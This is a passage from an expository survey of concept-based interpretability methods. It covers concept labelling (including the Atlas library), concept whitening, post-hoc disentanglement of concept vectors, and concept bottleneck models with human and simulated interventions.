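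### Identifying a factor and naming it

Identifying a factor also does not name it. If an algorithm recovers size and brightness in an arbitrary order, someone must vary each dimension, look at the results and choose a word for it. Researchers increasingly automate that choice for SAEs. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) calls automatic naming "unprincipled" because existing studies check the descriptions by inspection or with stand-ins such as CLIP's similarity score. Neither method measures whether a description is faithful to what the dimension represents.

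Identified factors may also not match words one to one. *CoLiDR* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2024) gives examples from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "black hair", "blonde hair", "wavy hair" and "straight hair". One factor for hair colour and another for hair texture might generate such pictures, and each of these labels would then describe only part of one factor's range. A label such as "attractive" depends on many factors at once. *CoLiDR* therefore learns factors with a β-VAE, then uses concept labels to train a second stage to combine the factors into named concepts. This second stage would be needed even if the factors were identified perfectly.

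If a dimension must predict the label "wavy hair", it has a name from the start, and rotations of the latent space no longer all fit the training objective equally well. However, any fault in the list of concepts or in their labels becomes part of what the network learns.

### Deciding what goes on the list

The usual aim is to choose a complete set of concepts, one that contains all the information the input has about the task label. Formally, I(c; y) = I(x; y), where x is the input, c is the list of concept values and y is the label. Sinha and colleagues note that completeness is a common assumption in concept-based models. It is hard to check on real data because nobody knows the true value of I(x; y).

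In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) created a task with a known answer to test the effect of an incomplete list of concepts. They generated pictures of two types of fictional robot. A robot's type depended on body parts such as its head and feet, and the feet came in ten variants, five pointed and five flat. They then trained concept bottleneck models, which predict the concepts and then use those predictions to predict the label.

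One model used the seven concepts in the true rule, including whether the feet were pointed. Another used twelve, replacing the foot concept with a separate concept for each foot variant in the training pictures. An annotator might have made this list from those pictures, which showed only six of the ten variants. An ordinary network without concepts was 88 per cent accurate. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with their true values, the seven-concept model reached 92.0 per cent and the twelve-concept model only 85.7 per cent.

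The loss came almost entirely from the 40 per cent of test robots with unfamiliar feet. For these, all six foot concepts were correctly "absent", so the model had no information about whether the feet were pointed. It was right on 77 per cent of these robots and 92 per cent of the others. The longer, more detailed list was therefore less complete than the short one. When a list is incomplete, training also rewards a network for encoding the missing information in the dimensions of the listed concepts.

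The best level of detail depends on the intended use. A broad concept like "pointed feet" covers variants that nobody has seen yet, but an engineer correcting one particular foot design needs a narrower concept. A list can include both levels, though the concepts will then overlap.

Labelling m concepts takes about m times as much work as labelling one, and errors accumulate when the task label depends on all of them. Skirzyński and colleagues illustrate this with a Sudoku checker that has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A single wrong concept makes it reject a valid board. If each concept is wrong independently with probability ε, the checker rejects a valid board with probability 1 − (1 − ε)²⁷, which is about 24 per cent when ε is 1 per cent.

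A long list of concepts can also improve task accuracy even if the concepts aren't meaningful. Some published models use thousands of concepts suggested by a language model. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), Debole, Passerini and colleagues found that several such models were less accurate at recognising birds when limited to a standard list of 112 concepts. They hypothesise that a longer list lets through more information about the label, whether or not the concepts correspond to anything.

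### Correlated concepts

Correlation between concepts limits how much a network can learn from labels. If two concepts agree in 900 of 1,000 training images, only 100 images show one without the other, and a detector that has learned the wrong concept is still right 90 per cent of the time. If the concepts always agree, no number of labels can separate them. In an example from Debole and colleagues, many of the bald people in the photographs have beards, so a network may predict a beard because it detects no hair on the head.

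The most direct remedy is to collect more examples of the rare combinations. If there are none to collect, merging the two concepts is more honest than giving them separate names. Forcing the dimensions to be statistically independent doesn't help, because two independent dimensions cannot both match two correlated concepts. The oracle impurity score is a better standard than independence, because it allows for the correlation between the true labels.

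Some concepts are related by definition. Hair that is entirely black cannot also be blonde, and a person with a beard must have facial hair. Concept lists that include such relations break the condition that every combination be possible, so the identifiability result that relies on it does not apply to them. Sinha and colleagues make the related point that mutually independent dimensions cannot represent a hierarchy of concepts.

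### Labels from people and from other models

Human labels are the usual standard, but they contain errors too. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed the ten datasets that appeared most often in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models. The most common, used in 72 of the papers, was CUB, a collection of 11,788 bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes. By their count, six of the ten datasets contain annotation errors or uncertain labels, five have missing labels, eight include subjective concepts, and all ten have at least one of these faults. Missing labels can also be ambiguous. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, a finding may have no value because the accompanying report did not mention it.

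Another option is to collect a separate set of examples for each concept. Concept whitening can learn "airplane" from a folder of airplane pictures while it learns the main task from other images that have no concept labels. This takes much less labelling, and the folder can be reused for other tasks. However, the pictures may share something besides the concept, such as a blue sky, or look unlike the images in the main task.

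The cheapest source of labels is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, which can label any concept someone can describe in words. Debole and colleagues measured the quality of these labels on three datasets that already had reliable labels. CLIP scored the similarity between each image and a description of the concept. Grounding DINO, an object detector, searched each image for the concept. LLaVA-Phi3, a small model that answers questions about images, classified the concept as present or absent. The table gives precision, the share of a model's labels that were correct, followed by recall, the share of the correct labels that it found.

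| Dataset | CLIP | Grounding DINO | LLaVA-Phi3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (rendered objects, 42 concepts) | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.13 / 0.13 |
| CelebA (faces, 39 concepts) | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.69 / 0.67 |
| CUB (birds, 112 concepts) | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The results were worst for plain coloured shapes, which a person would find easiest. Debole and colleagues suspect that the synthetic images were too unlike the models' training data. They add that larger models might do better at a higher cost, so the figures do not show the best labels a foundation model could give today. Quality varied so much between datasets that good labels for birds were no evidence of good labels for faces. Anyone who uses machine labels therefore needs to check a sample of them against human labels for the same task.

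Accuracy on the task does not replace that check. On the bird data, a model trained on CLIP's similarity scores recognised species almost as well as one trained on expert labels. Its F₁ score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.68, against 0.69 for the model with expert labels. But its disentanglement score was only 0.19, against 0.75 with expert labels and 0.60 with Grounding DINO's labels, which were much better than CLIP's.

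Skirzyński and colleagues saw a similar problem when CLIP labelled the twelve robot concepts. Replacing the resulting model's concept values with the true ones reduced its accuracy from 71.9 to 53.6 per cent, whereas the same correction raised the accuracy of the model with true labels from 77.6 to 85.7 per cent. The two models also used different training methods, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

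### Atlas, a library of over 33,000 concepts

Labelling a language model's training data by hand is infeasible, and until recently there was no suitable list of concepts to label it with. The company Guide Labs built both the list and the labels with a system called Atlas. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the concepts had to range from broad themes to fine detail, apply to short passages, include style as well as subject matter, cover the training data, and make sense to people.

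They began with 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code. They split these into 44 million chunks of whole sentences, each about 150 tokens long, or 256 for mathematics and code. The language model Mistral Small then gave each chunk about 10 to 15 free-form tags. One passage about a Pokémon game received tags such as "video-games", "how-to" and "neutral". This produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct.

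To turn tags into concepts, Madsen and colleagues converted each distinct tag into a vector and grouped the vectors into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would end up together. Mistral Small rated how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, then wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each cluster that passed. About 17,000 failed. The team then merged near-duplicates in several rounds, which left a final list of 33,732 labels, including some from outside the clusters. About 33,606 labels came from the clusters, and the rest came from short lists for tone, references to demographic groups and topics relevant to alignment. Some concepts still overlap or contain one another.

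The last step was to train a smaller model, the annotator, to assign these labels to any chunk. Its training examples were positive-only, meaning they listed the concepts the first stage had found in a chunk but didn't mark any concept as absent. The annotator then labelled about 11 billion chunks containing 1.5 trillion tokens. Each label applies to the whole chunk and doesn't show which words express the concept.

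Madsen and colleagues used Mistral Small again to judge the results, on a scale where 1 means a concept is absent from the chunk, 3 moderately present and 5 central. The original tags averaged 3.62, the merged concepts 3.50 and the annotator's labels 2.94. The team counted any score of 2 or more as a success, although 2 means only a weak or tangential connection. Using the same model to write and judge the tags could inflate the scores. However, on small samples of the tags and merged concepts, human ratings were about 0.4 points higher than the model's. The samples did not include the annotator's labels.

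A separate study asked whether the names meant anything to people. For each of 100 concepts, the researchers listed the words that were unusually common in chunks with that label, ranking each word w by

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

Nine people saw only these words, named each list and rated how clearly it formed a recognisable concept. Fifty-five per cent of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, and 17 per cent were 1 or 2.

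Eight people then rated how well several names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other participants. Names of different concepts with similar wording averaged 2.72, and names of neighbouring concepts in a subject classification averaged 2.08, so the raters were not just approving anything plausible. In direct comparisons, an Atlas name beat a human one with a probability of 0.62. The comparison was unequal because the human writers had seen only the word list, whereas Mistral Small had named each cluster from its tags.

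The result is good evidence that the naming procedure usually produces names that people recognise. It does not show that each name in the library is good, since 34 concepts are only about 0.1 per cent of the total, and the raters may have lacked the expertise to judge some technical ones. The raters also did not read the chunks, and a name can fit the typical words of its chunks even if the annotator attached it to many wrong passages and missed many right ones. The evidence for the labels themselves, which Guide Labs used to train its language model Steerling-8B, is therefore mainly the automatic judge's average of 2.94.

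## Aligning a layer's axes with concepts by whitening and rotation

Concept whitening uses a set of example images for each concept to set the directions of a layer's axes. Chen and colleagues built it as a module that replaces one normalisation layer in an image classifier. The module first removes the correlations between the layer's dimensions, then rotates the axes so that each concept's examples activate the axis assigned to that concept as strongly as possible.

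### Whitening

Batch normalisation, the usual kind, shifts and rescales each dimension to have mean 0 and variance 1, but leaves the dimensions correlated. Whitening removes the correlations as well. If μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the layer's activations, whitening turns an activation vector z into

ψ(z) = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Every dimension of the output has variance 1, and no two dimensions are correlated.

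If a matrix W meets this condition, so does QᵀW for any orthogonal matrix Q (QᵀQ = I), which rotates or reflects the space without stretching it. In the earlier example of two fair coins, C and D have variance 1 and no correlation, but so do the rotated values u and v, each of which mixes both coins. Whitening alone therefore doesn't determine whether each axis matches one concept or mixes several, so choosing Q requires the labelled examples.

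### Choosing the rotation

Let qⱼ, the j-th column of Q, be the axis for concept j, and let Xⱼ be that concept's set of nⱼ example images. Writing ψ(x) for the whitened activations of image x, Chen and colleagues maximise

Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) Σ_{x in Xⱼ} qⱼᵀψ(x), subject to QᵀQ = I

Each term in the objective is the average activation of one concept's examples on that concept's axis. The constraint keeps the axes at right angles, so no two can point in the same direction. The objective does not directly penalise an airplane example for activating the "bed" axis.

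Take a layer with two dimensions, mean zero and covariance

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

Suppose the "airplane" examples average (2, 1) and the "bed" examples average (1, 2). The activations have variance 3 along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 and variance 1 along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2. PCA whitening, one way to whiten them, takes each point's coordinates along these two diagonals and divides them by the standard deviations, √3 and 1. This moves the airplane average to (1.22, 0.71) and the bed average to (1.22, −0.71).

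The best axes are then q₁ = (1, 1)/√2 for "airplane" and q₂ = (1, −1)/√2 for "bed". Each concept's average is 1.37 on its own axis and 0.37 on the other.

The cosine of the angle between the two averages has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5, so the concepts are better separated but still not at right angles. Whitening uses the covariance of all the layer's activations, which does not determine the angle between two particular averages. Rotation cannot make the averages perpendicular either, because it leaves every angle unchanged. Concept whitening therefore guarantees uncorrelated axes, but an airplane can still have a nonzero score on the "bed" axis.

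### Training the module

Chen and colleagues use a different whitening matrix, ZCA, which rescales along the diagonals and then rotates the result back towards the original axes. In the symmetrical example above, it gives (1.37, 0.37) and (0.37, 1.37) directly, so Q isn't needed. In a real layer with hundreds of dimensions, Q is still needed to align the axes with the concepts.

Chen and colleagues improve Q in small steps because the activations change throughout training and each concept's score is not a plain average. An image layer produces a map of values for each dimension, with one value per location. They reduce this map to a single score by taking the largest value in each small neighbourhood and averaging those. If the activations stayed fixed and the scores were plain averages, the best Q would be UVᵀ, where M = USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of the matrix M whose columns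 are the concept averages.

Let G be the gradient of the alignment loss, which is the objective with its sign reversed. Each step computes

A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ

Q ← (I + (η/2)A)⁻¹ (I − (η/2)A) Q

where η is the step size. This is a Cayley update. An ordinary gradient step would stretch the axes and tilt them towards one another. Here Aᵀ = −A, which makes the matrix multiplying Q orthogonal for any η, so the axes keep their length and their right angles. In two dimensions, the update simply turns both axes through an angle of 2 arctan(ηa/2), where a is the size of the off-diagonal entry of A.

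Training alternates between updating the network on its main task for 20 batches, with Q fixed, and updating Q on one batch of examples from each concept, with the other weights fixed. The concept images therefore never train the earlier layers directly. They only affect how Q rotates what those layers already compute, so if a layer has no information that separates beds from airplanes, changing Q can't add it.

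The later layers have to adapt because batch normalisation usually comes just before a ReLU, and rotating the axes there changes which values the ReLU sets to zero. Chen and colleagues start from a trained network, swap in the module and train for one more pass through the data.

### What it costs in accuracy

Their main test used Places365, a set of photographs labelled with 365 kinds of scene. The concepts came from COCO, a separate set in which people drew boxes around 80 kinds of object. The researchers cropped each example image to its box. They bound three randomly chosen concepts to axes at a time and averaged the results over five runs and several choices of layer.

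| Network | Original accuracy (%) | With concept whitening (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6 | 53.3 |
| ResNet18 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| ResNet50 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3 | 55.5 |

All four networks stayed within one point of the original accuracy. Going from three concepts to nine lowered ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point. But the deepest layer tested in ResNet18 has 512 axes, so even nine concepts left nearly all of them unnamed.

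Results elsewhere have varied more. Joseph, Kiem and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds*, applied the method to a network that classifies crystals from graphs of their atoms. Accuracy was 84.94 per cent, compared with 85.58 per cent with batch normalisation. In a harder task on magnetism, they aligned the network with nine physical quantities. They reported an R² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.6 for simple electron counts and 0.4 to 0.5 for the best of the magnetic couplings. Their R² measures how well any dimension tracks a concept, so it is weak evidence that the assigned dimension does.

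The drop in performance was larger in a study of skin disease. Hou, Xu and Chen (2024), in *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, found that plain concept whitening reduced the AUC for diagnosis from 89.5 to 86.5 per cent on one dataset and from 80.9 to 79.5 per cent on another. Plain concept whitening still did better than all the concept bottleneck models they tried.

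### How well the concepts separate

Chen and colleagues next tested whether whitening separates concepts. They took images of seven concepts, computed the cosine between the activation vectors of every pair of images, and divided the average for pairs from different concepts by the average for pairs from the same concept. A low ratio means good separation. The ratio averaged 0.94 in a standard network and 0.35 in one with concept whitening.

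They also trained a standard network with an auxiliary loss that pushed certain units to classify the concepts. Its ratio was 0.85, hardly better than without concept labels, so training units to detect concepts is evidently not enough to spread the concepts out.

Chen and colleagues report that the average cosine between images of different concepts was 0.74 in both standard networks and 0.05 after whitening. Together with the ratio of 0.35, this implies that two images of the same concept had an average cosine of only about 0.14 after whitening, compared with almost 0.8 before. Whitening spread out nearly all the images, and those of different concepts more than those of the same one. The measure is also little evidence that the axes match their named concepts, because rotating the axes leaves cosines unchanged, so a whitened layer with a badly chosen Q would score about as well.

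The AUC scores do measure how well each axis matches its named concept, since they are computed by ranking images by their activation on that axis. The table gives results for ResNet18 with the module at an early or late layer, and with three ways of reducing a feature map to one number.

| Score taken from the map | "Airplane", layer 2 | "Airplane", layer 16 | "Bed", layer 2 | "Bed", layer 16 | "Person", layer 2 | "Person", layer 16 |
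|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.820 | 0.981 | 0.687 | 0.853 | 0.714 | 0.918 |
| Maximum | 0.716 | 0.992 | 0.589 | 0.904 | 0.759 | 0.969 |
| Average of local maxima | 0.818 | 0.993 | 0.692 | 0.906 | 0.757 | 0.966 |

Late layers did much better than early ones on every concept. Across 14 concepts and eight layers, the whitened axes generally scored higher than both the best single unit of a standard network and the directions that linear classifiers found in its activations.

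These scores measure only detection. Uncorrelated dimensions can still share information. Mahinpei and colleagues found other concepts leaking into whitened axes, as did *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*.

### What an early "airplane" axis picks up

At layer 2, the network has not yet computed any feature as complex as an airplane. Q can only align the "airplane" axis with the simple pattern that best matches the airplane examples, the pale object on a blue background described earlier. In the same layer, the "bed" axis responded to warm colours and the "person" axis to vertical streaks of light on a dark background.

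Even these descriptions depend on how the researchers scored the maps. The "person" axis responded to dense texture when they used the plain average, and the "bed" axis responded to boundaries between colours when they used the maximum. An early axis is therefore named after the examples used to train it, and its name is a poor guide to what it detects.

Chen and colleagues tracked how individual photographs ranked on the concept axes in a series of networks, each with the module at a different depth. A photograph of a bed with blue colouring ranked higher on the "airplane" axis than on the "bed" axis at the early layers, and this order reversed at the deeper layers. A photograph of a sunset ranked high on "bed" at layer 2 because of its warm colours, but it moved up the "airplane" ranking at deeper layers, perhaps because the network was using sky to detect airplanes.

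### Permutation importance

The shuffling test described earlier gives each axis a permutation importance, which is the ratio of the loss after shuffling to the original loss. The loss can be measured on a single class, such as "airfield", or on the whole task.

Chen and colleagues applied the test to a network that judged whether skin lesions were malignant, using 9,058 images and measuring each axis's importance over the whole task. Two axes were named "patient under 20" and "lesion at least 10 mm across". The age axis had an importance of about 1, meaning that shuffling it made no difference. The size axis mattered more than roughly three quarters of the layer's 512 axes.

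The most important axis had no concept assigned to it. In the images that activated it most, the activation came mainly from the borders of the lesions, and an irregular border is a well-known warning sign of melanoma. Chen and colleagues suggested asking doctors to label borders so that a future model could have an axis for them. This is a good use of the importance measure, because it shows which unlabelled axes are worth examining. However, the interpretation of this axis as "irregular border" is based on its top ten images, and nobody had labelled borders to check it.

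A low score can also be misleading. If the network can get the same information from other axes, shuffling one axis may barely affect performance even though the concept matters.

### Airplanes and sky

Most photographs of airplanes also show sky, so accurate "airplane" and "sky" axes would be correlated, but whitening makes all axes uncorrelated. Chen and colleagues recognised this problem in their original paper.

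The cost can be worked out. If two concept labels have correlation r, then two uncorrelated dimensions can match them with an average correlation of at most

(√(1 + r) + √(1 − r)) / 2

For two coins that agree 90 per cent of the time, r is 0.8 and the limit is 0.89. In this best case, the first axis has a correlation of only 0.45 with the second coin, compared with 0.8 between the coins themselves. A whitened "airplane" axis would thus understate how often airplanes appear with sky. The loss is modest at r = 0.8 but grows as the concepts become harder to tell apart, and at r = 0.99 the limit is 0.76.

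Chen and colleagues proposed, for later work, giving each general topic a subspace of several axes. Axes for different topics would stay uncorrelated, but axes within a topic, such as those for "airplane" and "sky", could be correlated. The covariance matrix would then be block-diagonal instead of the identity matrix.

### Hierarchies and subspaces

Related concepts cause problems for concept whitening, as co-occurring ones do. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification*, trained networks on 9,173 farm images in 21 classes, including three varieties of apple. With plain concept whitening, Melrose and Fuji apples appeared in the same corner when plotted on their two axes. With the module at layer 4, the five images that most activated the "Melrose" axis were all weeds.

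Their version arranges the concepts in a tree and adds a term to the objective so that examples of a parent concept such as "apple" also activate the axes of its children. Another loss pushes images of sibling classes apart while keeping them closer to each other than to images of less closely related classes. In the resulting plots, the apple varieties separated from one another but still formed a group. The evidence is mostly visual, though. Accuracy was 69.49 per cent against 69.25 for plain whitening, with a spread of more than 3 points between runs, so the two were effectively equal. Training the network to activate the "Fuji" axis for all apples also tends to make that axis less pure.

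Hou and colleagues dealt with images that contain several concepts, as most pictures of skin lesions do. They trained a separate classifier to recognise the concepts from image-level labels, and used it to mark the part of each image that best matched a given concept. When updating Q for that concept, they averaged only the activations inside the marked region. On one dataset, this raised the average AUC for detecting concepts from 74.8 to 77.4 per cent and recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that plain whitening had lost. Using random regions instead raised the AUC to 75.9 per cent, so part of the gain did not depend on locating the concept.

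A 2026 method comes closer to the proposal for subspaces. Barton, Le and colleagues, in *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability*, assign a group of axes to each broad concept, such as "nape colour" in birds. Some axes in the group have their own labels, such as "red nape", and others are free. Images with a specific label train Q as before. For an image x that has only the broad label, the objective rewards whichever axis in the group S responds most:

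max over j in S of qⱼᵀψ(x)

To test the free axes, they labelled black, green, red and white napes, then added birds with blue napes that had only the broad label. The free axis came to respond to the blue napes. The "green nape" axis worked less well, because some of its top images showed birds in front of green leaves.

Barton and colleagues then compared the purity of the axes, measured by AUC, with that of plain concept whitening. On bird photographs with 36 specific concepts, purity at layer 7 rose from 0.670 with plain concept whitening to 0.822 with their method. On Places365 with COCO objects, the advantage largely disappeared in the deeper layers. They attribute this difference to bird parts being adjacent and easy to confuse, while animals and sports equipment are already distinct. Accuracy usually fell by less than 2 points and always by less than 5.

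They also report that purity on the bird concepts rises from 0.616 to 0.865 when each specific concept is compared only with others in its group. This increase is harder to interpret because the starting value is far below the 0.822 reported for the same network and layer, although both scores are described as comparing a concept with all the others.

All three methods keep whitening's requirement that every axis be uncorrelated with every other, even within a group, so "airplane" and "sky" would face the same limit as before. Hou and colleagues list a softer constraint as future work.

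### Separating concept vectors after training

Another approach leaves the network as it is and adjusts the directions used to read it. A concept activation vector is a direction that points from the activations of images without a concept towards those of images with it. Researchers normally fit each vector separately, so concepts that occur together end up with similar vectors. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, fit them all at once by minimising

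L + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L is the usual loss for fitting the vectors, C is the matrix whose rows are the concept vectors, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If the vectors have length 1, CCᵀ contains the cosines between them, so the second term is zero when they are all at right angles to each other.

Requiring vectors to be at right angles is a weaker constraint than whitening. In the two-dimensional example, the original axes were at right angles, yet the activations along them had a correlation of 0.5. Vectors fitted this way can therefore be at right angles even when the activations along them are correlated, which suits concepts that occur together, such as "airplane" and "sky". The vectors are not axes of the layer, but a rotation of the layer could make them axes.

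Erogullari and colleagues tested the method with 40 labelled attributes of celebrity faces. The vectors became almost exactly perpendicular, and on average they detected their concepts nearly as well as before. For one network, values of α between 0.0001 and 1 fully separated the vectors and slightly improved detection, while much larger values ruined detection. The change in detection varied by concept, with "pale skin" gaining the most and "young" losing the most.

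They then used the vectors to edit faces with an image generator. Adding the ordinary "necktie" vector gave people neckties, but also moustaches and glasses. The adjusted vector added neckties with much less tendency to add moustaches and glasses. They showed this on example faces and did not count how often it worked.

A second test measured the side effects. The researchers trained a network to recognise blond hair after stamping a date on 40 per cent of the blond images and 0.5 per cent of the others, so that it learned to rely on the stamp. They also added a white box to half the stamped images and a tenth of the rest, so that the two marks were correlated. Subtracting the ordinary "timestamp" vector from the activations helped only slightly when every test image had a stamp, and it sharply reduced accuracy on clean images. With the adjusted vector, the network did well on both. This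 is direct evidence that separating the directions makes removal more precise, though it comes from one network and a shortcut that the researchers created.

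## Sending predictions through named concept units

Concept whitening names a few axes of a layer but leaves hundreds unnamed, and later layers can use any of them. In a concept bottleneck model, one layer contains exactly one unit for each named concept, and the rest of the network receives only those units. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its current form. It revived an idea that some systems for recognising faces and animals had used in 2009, before ordinary networks overtook them in accuracy.

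### The model and its two losses

An encoder g turns the input x into k concept values, and a label predictor f turns those values into a label:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Each training example needs an input, its true label y and its true concept values c. The concept loss adds up the errors on the individual concepts, and the task loss measures the error on the label:

L_concept = Σⱼ ℓ(ĉⱼ, cⱼ)

L_task = ℓ(ŷ, y)

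For binary concepts, ℓ is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The concept loss ties unit j to concept j, because it is low only if the unit predicts that concept. Koh and colleagues converted ordinary image networks by resizing one layer to k units and adding this loss.

Because f has no other input, a user can perform a test-time intervention by replacing ĉⱼ with the true value and running f again to get a new label.

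### Correcting one concept of a sparrow

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a small model that tells Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. It has six concepts, such as "striped chest", and a linear label predictor. A simplified version with four concepts and made-up weights shows how a correction works:

s = 3(striped chest) + 1(white throat) − 2(warm eyebrow) − 2(warm chest)

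P(Savannah) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose the encoder misses the stripes in a photograph of a Savannah sparrow. It outputs 0.1 for "striped chest", 0.8 for "white throat", 0.7 for "warm-coloured eyebrow" and 0.2 for "warm-coloured chest". Then s is −0.7 and P(Savannah) is 0.33, so the model predicts "Le Conte's". A user who can see the stripes sets "striped chest" to 1. This raises s by 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, to 2.0. P(Savannah) rises to 0.88 and the prediction changes to "Savannah".

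The benefit of a correction depends on which concept the user checks. Correcting "white throat" from 0.8 to 1 would have added only 0.2 and left the answer wrong. Correcting one value also leaves the other three unchanged, even if stripes make a warm-coloured chest less likely. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) note in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that some later versions model such dependencies between concepts.

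### Independent, sequential and joint training

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts. Independent training fits g to the concept labels and fits f to the true concept values, although f will receive predicted values in use. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's outputs, so f can adapt to the encoder's mistakes. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

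L_task + λL_concept

With λ near zero, this gives an ordinary network. As λ grows, it approaches sequential training.

The tests used the CUB bird photographs, with 200 species and 112 concepts, and 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs. The X-ray task was to predict arthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 3, and the table gives the root mean square error. These 2020 figures are out of date, but they show how the methods differ.

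| Training | Wrong species (%) | Wrong bird concepts (%) | Error in arthritis grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0 | 3.4 | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3 | 3.4 | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9 | 3.1 | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5 | 9.3 (linear probe) | 0.441 |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy on the bird task but not on the knee task. Joint training recovered most of the lost accuracy on the bird task, because the task loss could adjust the concept values to better predict the label. This also lets the values encode information other than the concepts they are named for.

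Correcting just two X-ray concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When the researchers corrected all ten, the independently trained model did best. Its label predictor had learned from true concept values, which are what corrections supply. A joint model with a very small λ got slightly worse when corrected. Good accuracy on both concepts and labels did not guarantee useful corrections. When Koh and colleagues replaced the small nonlinear label predictor with a linear one, accuracy was similar but corrections helped less, and they could not explain why.

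In the sequential and joint bird models, f received each concept as a logit, the raw score that a sigmoid function converts into a probability. A certain "yes" has an infinite logit, so Koh and colleagues corrected concepts by setting their logits to the 5th or 95th percentile, as described earlier. Passing probabilities to f instead made corrections work better, but raised the joint model's species error from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent.

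Results on CUB also tend to overstate the benefit of interventions. To clean up noisy labels, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept values, decided by majority vote. Supplying enough of those values therefore nearly identifies the species. When intervening, they corrected only concepts visible in the photograph, but they acknowledged that the results were still optimistic.

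### When people make the corrections

Most intervention experiments copy corrections from the dataset's labels. Bogani and colleagues instead asked 342 people to classify ten photographs of the two sparrows, after checking the concept labels by hand. The model classified eight of the ten correctly. People working alone were 73 per cent accurate. Accuracy was 79 per cent for those who saw the model's answer, 82 per cent for those who also saw its concepts, and 83 per cent for those who could change the concepts. Both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone, but not significantly better than people who saw only the answer.

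About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Among those who did, accuracy was 86 per cent, significantly higher than among people who saw only the answer. This difference may partly reflect who chose to edit, since more careful people may have been more willing to do so. Participants changed 33 per cent of the wrongly detected concepts and 5 per cent of the correct ones, so they edited sensibly but left most mistakes uncorrected.

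The same researchers ran a study on fraudulent emails with 363 people, using vaguer concepts such as "time pressure". Every kind of AI support helped, but editing concepts brought no further gain. Interventions helped people in these studies much less than simulations with perfect corrections would suggest.

Simulated expert mistakes help explain the difference. In the robot task described earlier, Skirzyński and colleagues gave a model the full list of seven concepts. Setting at most one concept per robot to its true value raised accuracy from 84.5 to 91.8 per cent. A simulated expert who was right about each concept 80 per cent of the time raised it to 88.6 per cent with one correction, but only to 86.0 per cent when asked about every uncertain concept, because each extra question was another chance to replace a correct value with a wrong one.

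A language model answered about as many concept questions correctly as the expert, but its corrections lowered accuracy slightly, to 83.6 per cent. It erred mainly on whether a robot had knees, which was also the concept the encoder most often got wrong. The average accuracy of the person or system making corrections is therefore a poor guide to how useful the corrections are.

Named concepts can also help when nobody corrects them. Skirzyński and colleagues let models defer uncertain Sudoku boards to a person, and required 99 per cent accuracy on the rest. The concept bottleneck model handled 80 per cent of boards by itself, while an ordinary network handled only 3 per cent. This is close to a best case, because the 27 concepts fully determine whether a board is valid.

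### Hard values

A hard bottleneck rounds each concept value to 0 or 1 before passing it on. In the sparrow example, 0.49 and 0.01 for "striped chest" would both become 0, so f could not use the difference between them. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes this as reducing leakage but lowering accuracy. It also describes a compromise that draws several random sets of 0s and 1s according to the predicted probabilities and averages the resulting labels.

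Hard values make the link between a unit and its name easy to state, and a correction sets the unit to a value that appeared in f's training. But rounding discards the model's uncertainty about a concept along with any hidden information. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) compared hard models with soft ones whose training penalised excess information. The hard models started far less accurate and improved much more slowly with the first few corrections, especially on a collection of animal photographs. They reached high accuracy only after a large share of the concepts had been corrected, and few users are likely to correct that many.

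### Extra units without names

If the concept list is incomplete, a hybrid model can add units with no concept labels. The label predictor then computes f(ĉ, r), where r contains the extra units' values. These units can encode information the list omits, but they can also encode the listed concepts. If r already indicates a plain chest, changing the "striped chest" unit may have little effect on the prediction. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) found that their hybrids were accurate, but that correcting the concept units barely changed the accuracy.

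More recent work suggests that the training was largely to blame. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, added a third loss, computed with every concept set to its true value:

L_task + λL_concept + μℓ(f(c, r), y)

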